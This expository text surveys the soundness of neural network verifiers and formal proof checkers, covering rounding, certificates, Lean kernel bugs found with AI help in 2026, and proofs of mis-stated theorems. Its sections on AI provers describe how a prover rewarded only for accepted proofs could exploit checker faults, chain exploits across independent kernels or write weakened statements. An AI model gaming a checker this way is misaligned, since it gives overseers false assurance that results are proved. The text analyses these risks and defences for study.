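A clean result on this benchmark is only weak evidence of soundness. Each verifier had 100 seconds per question and usually gave no answer in that time, and an unanswered question cannot reveal a bug. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them drop a random share of new cases. On the four networks they tried, the benchmark exposed the fault only when the share reached 38% to 45%. This is probably because each split creates two cases, so a verifier that drops 30% of them still keeps 1.4 per split on average, and its list of open cases grows until time runs out.

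### Rounding and deployed networks

The 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 binary digits, so it has no way to store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of an addition then affects the result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Suppose a network's margin m is this sum minus ½. With exact arithmetic the margin is ½, so the specification m > 0 holds. A program that adds from left to right computes −½, so the running network violates the specification even though the proof about exact numbers is correct.

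A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval between them contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier with this property theoretically sound, and calls it practically sound if its bounds also contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Those outputs depend on the number format, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of operations. That order can change between runs when a processor adds many numbers in parallel.

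The sum above shows how a verifier can have the first property without the second. If the verifier adds from left to right, it gets the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] for 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves [0, 2], which contains both possible results. If it subtracts first, it rounds nothing and its interval contains only 1, which is the correct sum but excludes the 0 that a left-to-right program returns.

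Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed program may add numbers in any order, there is always some sum and some order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. A verifier could get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result, but they suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

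To test existing verifiers, researchers made five versions of a handwritten-digit classifier whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. Two are sensitive to the number format and three to the order of addition. Each version classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in a harmless environment and 0.11% in a harmful one. The researchers ran the three order-sensitive versions in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, an ordinary or graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. The first version failed in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. In one case, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised the first version's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

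Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. A practically sound verifier should not prove robustness for any of these images.

| Altered network | Configurations that wrongly proved robustness |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order-sensitive, first version | 0 of 10 |
| Order-sensitive, second version | 6 of 10 |
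| Order-sensitive, third version | 10 of 10 |

One could dispute the last row because the third version never misbehaved in any environment tested. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably list the orders a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them.

They also ran an older test, by Zombori and colleagues, that targets rounding errors inside the verifier. Of the eight configurations that produced a result, three failed, and all three rely on numerical optimisation. The five that passed still failed the deployment tests, so careful rounding in the verifier does not solve the problem those tests target.

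These networks were deliberately built to go wrong in this way, and the experiment does not show how often an ordinary trained network does. The risk is small for a network whose margins are much larger than its rounding errors, and greatest when the network comes from a supplier the user does not trust. Differences between exact and floating-point arithmetic can also matter without sabotage. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to specifications that a verifier has proved for exact numbers.

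Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they think one would need a tightly controlled environment. If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier that follows the program's order, precision and rounding can compute bounds that contain its actual output.

### A certificate for one case

Testing can expose some bugs in a verifier, but a certificate lets someone check a particular answer without trusting the verifier. A counterexample is a short certificate for the answer "violated", but to certify "holds", the verifier must justify every case it discarded.

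Once the verifier has fixed the relevant ReLUs in a case, the case is a list of linear equations and inequalities, and the claim is that they have no solution. By Farkas' lemma, a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. A correct claim therefore always has a certificate, which consists of these multipliers.

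Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two neuron outputs, z₁ and z₂. The bounds for the case require each output to be at most 1/8, and a violation would need them to add up to at least 1/3:

- z₁ ≤ 1/8
- z₂ ≤ 1/8
- −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1/3

The certificate is (1, 1, 1). Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/3 = −1/12, which is false, so no values of z₁ and z₂ satisfy all three.

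A checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero. If a faulty solver returned (2, 1, 1), a z₁ would remain on the left and the checker would reject it. Negative multipliers have to be forbidden, as in β-CROWN, because they can produce a contradiction from inequalities that have solutions. For example, z ≤ 1 and z ≤ 2 have many solutions, but the multipliers 1 and −1 would turn them into 0 ≤ −1.

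Gokavarapu's certificates contain only rational numbers (fractions), and the checker calculates with them exactly. The solver can use floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, as long as it converts them to fractions that pass the check. Gokavarapu proves that if the inequalities have rational coefficients and no solution, a rational certificate exists with at most one more nonzero multiplier than there are variables. The example above reaches this limit, with three multipliers for two variables. In Gokavarapu's encoding each ReLU adds two variables, so for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs the limit is roughly 600 multipliers per case. The worked examples have only one or two ReLUs, so they show how the method works but not how much computation it needs on real networks.

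### From a search tree to a proof

A verifier can turn a branch-and-bound search into a proof by saving its tree of splits and attaching a certificate to each leaf, which is a case it discarded. The proof for the toy network from earlier, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2, needs two leaves. Let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the network's two ReLUs, which receive x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). The network's output is y = −r₁ − r₂, so a counterexample to y > −5 would need r₁ + r₂ ≥ 5. The proof splits on the first ReLU.

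- **Active.** Here r₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = 0, so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5. Adding this to x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −1.
- **Inactive.** Here r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −x₁ − x₂, so a counterexample needs −x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5. Adding this to −x₁ ≤ 2 and −x₂ ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −1 again.

The checker confirms that the two branches cover both states of the ReLU, then checks each leaf. In the active branch, r₂ is 0 because the second ReLU's input cannot be positive. Farkas' lemma does not cover this step, which depends on the ReLU's nonlinearity. The proof records such steps as lemmas, each with a certificate for the bound on the neuron's input and a rule that derives the ReLU's output from that bound.

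Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, in a form that tolerates small errors in the multipliers. Write s for the first ReLU's input. In the active branch, x₁ + x₂ − s = 0 and s − r₁ = 0, with s ≥ 0 and r₁ ≥ 5. Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ − r₁ = 0, but the left side is at most 2 + 2 − 5 = −1. If rounding changes the second multiplier from 1 to 0.99, the left side becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.01s − 0.99r₁, and the s no longer cancels. The checker then uses the known limits of the variables to compute an upper bound of 4 − 0 − 4.95 = −0.95, so the left side still cannot equal 0.

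The length of such a proof depends on the search. The earlier twenty-input example needed 2²¹ − 1 cases, so its proof would have more than a million leaves, while a counterexample for a network of that size is twenty numbers. A poor splitting rule therefore lengthens both the search and the proof, and a longer proof takes more computation to check.

### Removing what the proof does not need

Much of a proof's length comes from lemmas. A verifier derives many bounds because they might help later, and by default it stores a justification for each one. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the lemmas that turn out to be unnecessary. Their program works backward from the contradiction at a leaf to find every lemma it depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and can delete the rest.

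A lemma may be unnecessary even if the proof uses it. In one example, the contradiction at a leaf is 0 ≤ −2, and it relies on a lemma that lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. Restoring the old bound changes the contradiction to 0 ≤ −1, which is still false, so the lemma can be removed.

The order in which the program tries to remove lemmas is another unverified heuristic. A bad order leaves the proof longer than it could be. If the program deleted a lemma that a leaf needed, the checker would reject the proof.

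On six sets of questions, the version of proof reduction that Isac and colleagues recommend made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time on five of the sets and made no real difference on the sixth. For the ACAS Xu networks, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 certificates to 53,000, and the time to check it fell from 66 seconds to 8. For a digit classifier with 1,750 ReLUs, checking had taken 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds of verification, and the reduction cut it to 365 seconds.

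Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more often. With a 16 GB limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 specifications. Deleting unused lemmas during the search eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proved specifications to 107. The recommended version, which removes more lemmas but needs more computation to find them, proved 96.

### Checkers and what they cost

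A certificate is only as reliable as its checker. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a separate checker and proved it sound in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove theorems about their own code. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

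Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write in *PICID* that they know of only one formally verified checker for proofs about neural networks. They say it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers rely on, which limits it to small networks.

To handle larger networks, the verifier PICID uses a proof checker that has not been formally verified. PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for logical formulas, and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format from SMT solving. An independent program, Carcara, checks these proofs with exact arithmetic. Carcara is much smaller than PICID, and people other than PICID's developers use and maintain it.

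PICID also uses certificates to guide its search. When it closes a leaf, it identifies the splits that the contradiction depends on. Suppose the verifier has fixed the states of ten neurons, but the contradiction uses only the fact that neuron A is active. Then A cannot be active in any counterexample, and PICID can rule out that state for the rest of the search. On specifications that hold, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average as a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs.

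In the table, PICID ran on 16 processor cores and the checker ran on one. The times are averages over the specifications that PICID reported as holding.

| Questions | ReLUs per network | "Holds" answers | Fully checked proofs | Verification | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| Control systems | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 158 s | 71 s |
| Text classifiers | 128 | 263 | 216 | 124 s | 244 s |
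| Digit classifiers | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 520 s | 263 s |

Carcara fully confirmed proofs for 527 of the 598 "holds" answers, or 88%. The paper's headline figure of over 99% counts only the proofs that PICID produced and Carcara finished checking. PICID settled 54 of the other answers while initially simplifying the problem, a stage that produces no proof. Another 12 checks ran out of time or memory. Carcara rejected two proofs, and three others contained holes, steps that PICID marks as unjustified because its own test of the certificate failed.

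One of these incomplete proofs was for a wrong answer. PICID had returned "holds" for a question about a control system, but Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in the proof marked the cases where the mistake could have happened. A user who accepted only complete proofs would have treated the answer as unproved.

Requiring detailed proofs makes verification slower. On the ACAS Xu questions, NeuralSAT reported that 135 specifications held, taking 76 seconds on average. It uses fast bounding methods that PICID leaves out because their results are harder to turn into detailed proofs. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 answers had a proof that passed its own checker, and those checks took 2,816 seconds on average and relied on a floating-point solver. PICID settled fewer questions overall but confirmed 98 answers with exact arithmetic.

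### Proving the bounding rules once

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, which would make a certificate for each answer unnecessary. This is very hard for a complete verifier. According to Isac and colleagues, a recent verifier written and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq can handle only networks with a few neurons.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) checks the rules that compute bounds. A developer writes the rule for each type of layer in a small language called ConstraintFlow. A program called ProveSound uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule could ever exclude a real output, given correct bounds on its inputs. For a ReLU, for example, the upper line must lie on or above the graph for every possible pair of limits l and u. ProveSound uses symbols in place of particular weights and neurons,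 so one successful proof covers networks of any size.

A proof in ProveSound, like VERAPAK's Dafny proof, applies to a mathematical description and not to the program that runs. Singh and colleagues chose this approach because the code in libraries such as auto_LiRPA is large and intricate, and so very difficult to verify directly. The average-pooling bug was in that code. A developer could prove the pooling rule in ProveSound and still make the same mistake when writing a fast version of it.

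### What a checked certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a list of formulas has no solution, but someone still has to make sure that the formulas express the intended requirement. In VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifications, users describe a violation of the requirement. To prove y > −5, they ask for an input with y ≤ −5. If someone typed −50 by mistake, the verifier could produce a valid proof of the weaker statement y > −50, and the checker would accept it.

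Such mistakes are hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and that the format has no formally defined meaning. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, generate these long files automatically from short definitions. Rescaling inputs is another risk. An aircraft's computer measures distance in feet or metres, but the network usually receives a rescaled number. If the specification and the aircraft's software rescale the distance differently, the proof covers the wrong set of situations.

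The formulas must also describe the right network. Verifiers usually read networks from files in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics either. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence and refers to outside software for some other operations. If the program that translates the file into equations misread how far a pooling window moves, the verifier and the checker would receive the same wrong equations, and the certificate would pass. PICID's proofs begin only after Marabou has simplified the question, so the checker would also miss an error in the simplification.

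Finally, a certificate checked in exact rational arithmetic proves a property of the network as computed with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds at nearly every step. The rounding can also vary, because an ONNX file does not fix the order of additions, and the software that runs it may choose between several ways to compute a convolution or merge neighbouring layers to save time. Networks that calculate only with integers avoid many of these problems, because integer sums do not depend on order unless a number grows too large for its format. But most leading verifiers model networks with real numbers, and verifying an integer network requires a different encoding.

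## AI provers and the checkers they must satisfy

A language model that writes proofs for a proof assistant plays the same role as the solvers that supply multipliers for a certificate, but it is a much stronger guide. A proof assistant is a program for stating theorems in a formal language and checking their proofs down to the basic rules of logic. The model may find a proof in any way, because the proof must still pass the checker.

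Figures in Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, suggest how much faster AI can write formal proofs than people can. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and fills about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. At 13 million lines, it is far longer than anyone is likely to read, so confidence in it depends on the checker.

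### What the kernel checks

In Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, a human or AI writes source code, and a component called the elaborator expands it into a proof term that records every logical step. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the proof term. The language model and the elaborator are both outside the trusted base.

Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. When a proof term applies this function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A, and rejects the whole term if the model supplied a proof of some other statement. Most of the kernel's work consists of checks like this, and a single missing check can let an invalid proof through.

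Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, draw the usual conclusion that the kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". This extends the soundness argument for branch and bound to proofs in general, and both arguments require the checker, and the compiler and runtime it depends on, to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a bug in the runtime.

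A mistake in a kernel can do more damage than a mistake in a neural network verifier. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA affected only networks with certain layers. In Lean's logic, the statement False has no valid proof, and every other statement follows from it. If a bug makes the kernel accept a proof of False, anyone can extend that proof into an accepted proof of any statement.

### How many accepted proofs are false

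Critics object that a strong search rewarded for proofs the checker accepts will also find faults in the checker. Unrestricted slopes in α-CROWN caused the same problem on a small scale, and a better optimiser reached an invalid bound sooner.

A short calculation shows when this matters. Suppose each run of an AI prover ends in one of three ways. It finds a real proof with probability p, it finds a false proof that the checker accepts with probability q, or it finds nothing. The share of accepted proofs that are false is then

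q / (p + q).

The table uses q = 0.001, which is an illustration and not a measured rate.

| Chance of a real proof per run (p) | False share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.0005 | 67% |
| 0 (the theorem is false) | 100% |

The same prover and checker are therefore much less reliable on hard theorems than on easy ones. An overall success rate can obscure this difference. Suppose the prover makes 1,000 runs on theorems with p = 0.2 and another 1,000 on theorems with p = 0.0005. On average, the checker accepts about 200 real proofs and two false ones, so only 1% of the accepted proofs are false. But on the hard theorems alone, it accepts twice as many false proofs as real ones.

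Repeating the runs until the checker accepts something makes an acceptance more likely but doesn't change the share. At p = 0.0005, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one accepted false proof.

The model assumes that q is the same for every theorem. A proof of False can be used to prove any theorem, but a prover may be less likely to look for one when it can prove the theorem legitimately. The model also assumes that q stays constant. A prover that has found a fault could use it in every later run until someone repairs it, and training that rewards accepted proofs could make this more common. "False" here describes the proof, and the theorem may still be true and provable.

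### Faults that AI found in 2026

The same model can be good at both proving theorems and finding faults in proof checkers. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof about Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that the model had no human help beyond the prompt and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. In a March experiment, the same model looked for faults in checkers and, with tips from experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

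The experiment doesn't show what the model would have found without the tips. Finding no fault in Lean also didn't prove that Lean had none, just as a failed attack on a neural network doesn't prove that the network is robust. Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the fault. Such programs are possible because Lean files can contain metaprograms, which Lean runs as it processes the files.

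Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel omitted a check when processing a certain kind of data type.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and then released corrected versions. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer, considers the bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

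The developers then looked for more faults with help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who used an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six more changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three as repairs to soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. OpenAI's internal models contributed to further repairs in August. These searches were aimed at finding faults, so they show that a determined search can succeed but don't give a value of q for ordinary proving.

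Another fault was outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and trusting the result, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one operation on strings, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* recounts how the security company noticed this while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. The mismatch allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted.

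Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error behind this fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. A careful user could have noticed the problem earlier, because Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, and the list for this proof included an extra axiom for the compiled code.

### Isolated checking and quick repair

The first defence is to keep the code that comes with a proof away from the kernel. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest, starts from a trusted file containing the statement. It processes the submitted file in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exports the proof term. A kernel in a separate process then checks that term, so the submitted code cannot tamper with the kernel.

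Isolation would have stopped the fault that Hulin found, but not the false Collatz proof, whose flaw was in the proof term itself. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 list six fixes for actual or possible soundness bugs, and two of the bugs affected Comparator users.

Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, since the false Collatz proof needed one to reach the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory, and because soundness should not depend on whether an untrusted part of the system can build a bad term.

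Repairing a known fault quickly shortens the time during which a prover can use it, but doesn't help with proofs that an older kernel accepted unless someone checks them again. A repair can also miss a copy of the same mistake. In August, the developers corrected a test in one part of the kernel, then had to make the same correction in another file.

Rechecking large proofs takes a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

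### How independent the checkers are

Lean stores proof terms, so a separately written kernel can also check them. The best-known alternative is nanoda, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes as an independent implementation in Rust.

The value of a second checker depends on how often it accepts a false proof that has already passed the first. In the calculation above, with p = 0.0005 and q = 0.001, the false share of accepted proofs falls from 67% to 2% if the second checker accepts one in a hundred of those false proofs, but only to 50% if it accepts half of them.

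In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that the second check helps. He compares storing proof terms to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. The false Collatz proof had also passed nanoda.

The evidence from the following weeks is more favourable to second checkers, although not entirely so.

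| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Missing check behind the false Collatz proof, July | Yes, but only an outdated version with a separate bug |
| Mistakes found in OpenAI's search, July | No |
| Mistake in reusing the results of earlier comparisons, August | No, it caught both false proofs |
| Faulty test for whether something is a statement, August | Yes |
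| Memory error in Lean's runtime, August | No, because it doesn't use that runtime |

The August rows come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). These results contradict Paulson's broader point, since nanoda caught errors that passed the official kernel. But the results came from deliberate tests, and nanoda accepted one of the August proofs, apparently because it shared the official kernel's mistake.

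The Collatz case shows why to be careful about multiplying probabilities. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false proof in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors, but a prover searching for any proof the checkers will accept can look for a fault in each checker separately and then build one proof that exploits both. If each fault takes 1,000 runs to find, the total is about 2,000 runs rather than a million, provided the two exploits can be combined.

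The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the nature of the kernel bug allowed one proof to exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, another checker. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before the Lean kernel bug was reported. Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. A public fix protects users who install it, but a prover can also learn from it what to try against users who have not.

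Some checkers have a common origin, so they are not fully independent. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the Collatz bug. The experimental checker sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, it rejected all 49 false proofs in a test set, but a test set contains only known tricks. Ancestry does not perfectly predict which bugs a checker has, since Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the August bug that nanoda missed.

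### Smaller and verified kernels

Paulson would prefer to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining data types, and the Collatz fault was in the code for those rules. HOL Light and HOL4, proof assistants that follow the LCF design, have kernels that contain only a few basic principles. Programs outside the kernel construct data types and recursive functions from these principles, so a mistake in those programs cannot produce a contradiction. This takes a great deal of work. A prover that moved to another system would also lose direct access to mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

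One can also prove that a kernel is correct. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to verify a Lean kernel within Lean itself, and by then the project had already exposed one soundness bug. In July 2026 the proof still did not cover data type definitions. De Moura says that completing that part would have revealed the Collatz bug.

By October, Lean came with a verified kernel called con-leche (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The theorem states that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they have a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which they are all true. False is not true in any such structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The kernel checks all of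 mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

This is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked the AI-written proof about con-leche, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof of correctness through. The theorem also assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover con-leche's compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two different compilers and runtimes.

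Lean's most cautious setting runs six checkers in a sandbox: the official kernel, a version of it with extra protection against memory errors, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. These represent only about three separate lines of development, since lean4lean derives from the official kernel and con-ron from con-leche.

De Moura reports that the current method of external checking, which exports a proof and checks it again, does not scale to developments of tens of millions of lines, and one existing project has more than 50 million. AI makes proofs of this length practical, and they are the hardest both for people to read and to check independently.

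### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it received, and that statement may contain a mistake. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute and Hernández (2025) separate this problem from attempts to trick Lean into proving False. Checking the proof with more kernels will not catch a mistake in the statement, because it can occur even when the software works correctly.

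Xena gives a simple example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might formalize it as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This claim is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will therefore reject every attempted proof of it.

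A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because an honest prover may succeed. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required the exponent n to be a multiple of 4, the result would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. The proof would be correct, but it would not prove the full theorem.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately created such a mistake for Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version requires two primes whose sum minus the target equals zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for 20 and any larger target. Comparator's online version reported that all six kernel checks had accepted the proof. In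 a separate test of 999,998 even targets, 3 and 3 added up to the target only for 6.

Nobody proposed this example as a real proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and it is short enough for an expert to spot the mistake quickly. Real statements can be much harder to read. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups.

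According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the classification's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving one of the groups out of the definitions, because the classification would then be false and a sound kernel would have rejected every proof. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

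A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 of 290 results with Lean code in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

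### Checking the statement

If the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and its reward depends only on acceptance, it can succeed by writing a weak statement. Fixing the statement before the search begins helps prevent this. Comparator takes the statement from a trusted file, so the prover cannot replace it with an easier one. But the trusted file can itself contain a mistake, such as the false version of Goldbach's conjecture.

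Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. Using definitions from mathlib reduces this work because human experts have already checked them.

One can also test the statement by evaluating it on particular cases, as Karazoupis did with the target 20, or by asking the prover to derive a familiar consequence. A correct statement of Goldbach's conjecture implies that two primes add up to 20, but nobody could derive this from the false version's answer of 3 and 3.

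OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid motion can develop infinite values, along with an AI translation of the proof into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop).

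If the formal statement is right and the kernel is sound, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if its argument differs from the written one. It cannot show that the written argument is correct. This use of a proof assistant requires only that experts agree on the meaning of one particular statement, and the general result about ambiguity doesn't rule that out.

Mistakes in the statements being proved limit how much a better kernel can help. In the earlier calculation, suppose that one tenth of q, or 0.0001, comes from proofs of the wrong statement and the rest from faults in the checker. At p = 0.0005, a perfect kernel would reduce the false share from 67% to 17%. Reducing it further would require fewer mistakes in the statements.

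## Turning explanations of a model into proofs about it

A proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from, so a researcher's theory of how a network works can serve as a verifier's untrusted guide. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internal parts to work out step by step how they produce its behaviour. Its results are hypotheses, which researchers usually support with experiments such as switching off a component and measuring what changes.

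Such experiments can mislead. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts that two groups published conflicting explanations of the same model, both apparently valid.

An explanation can safely guide a proof if it is used only to choose how to simplify the calculation, and the proof allows for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network's margin on some input is 5. If a good explanation accounts for 4.8 of this, and a calculation from the weights shows that the rest of the network adds or subtracts at most 0.3, then the margin is provably at least 4.5. A mistaken explanation might account for −1, with the rest adding or subtracting up to 7, which gives a lower bound of −8. That bound is useless but still true, because the limit on the rest is calculated from the actual weights. If the researcher ignored the rest, the result would be only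 as reliable as the explanation.

### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to build proofs this way, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. They aimed to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with much less computation than running the model on every list.

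The researchers examined the inner workings of one model and found a simple mechanism. Its attention step gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest one dominates. The order of the list and a direct path from the last number to the output have little effect. Measurements on the other 150 models were consistent with this mechanism.

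Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Each strategy has a procedure that computes a lower bound on a model's true accuracy from its weights, and a theorem that the bound is valid for any weights. If a model attended most to the smallest number, the procedure would still return a valid bound, though probably one close to zero.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
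|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every list. It needs no explanation and gives the exact accuracy.

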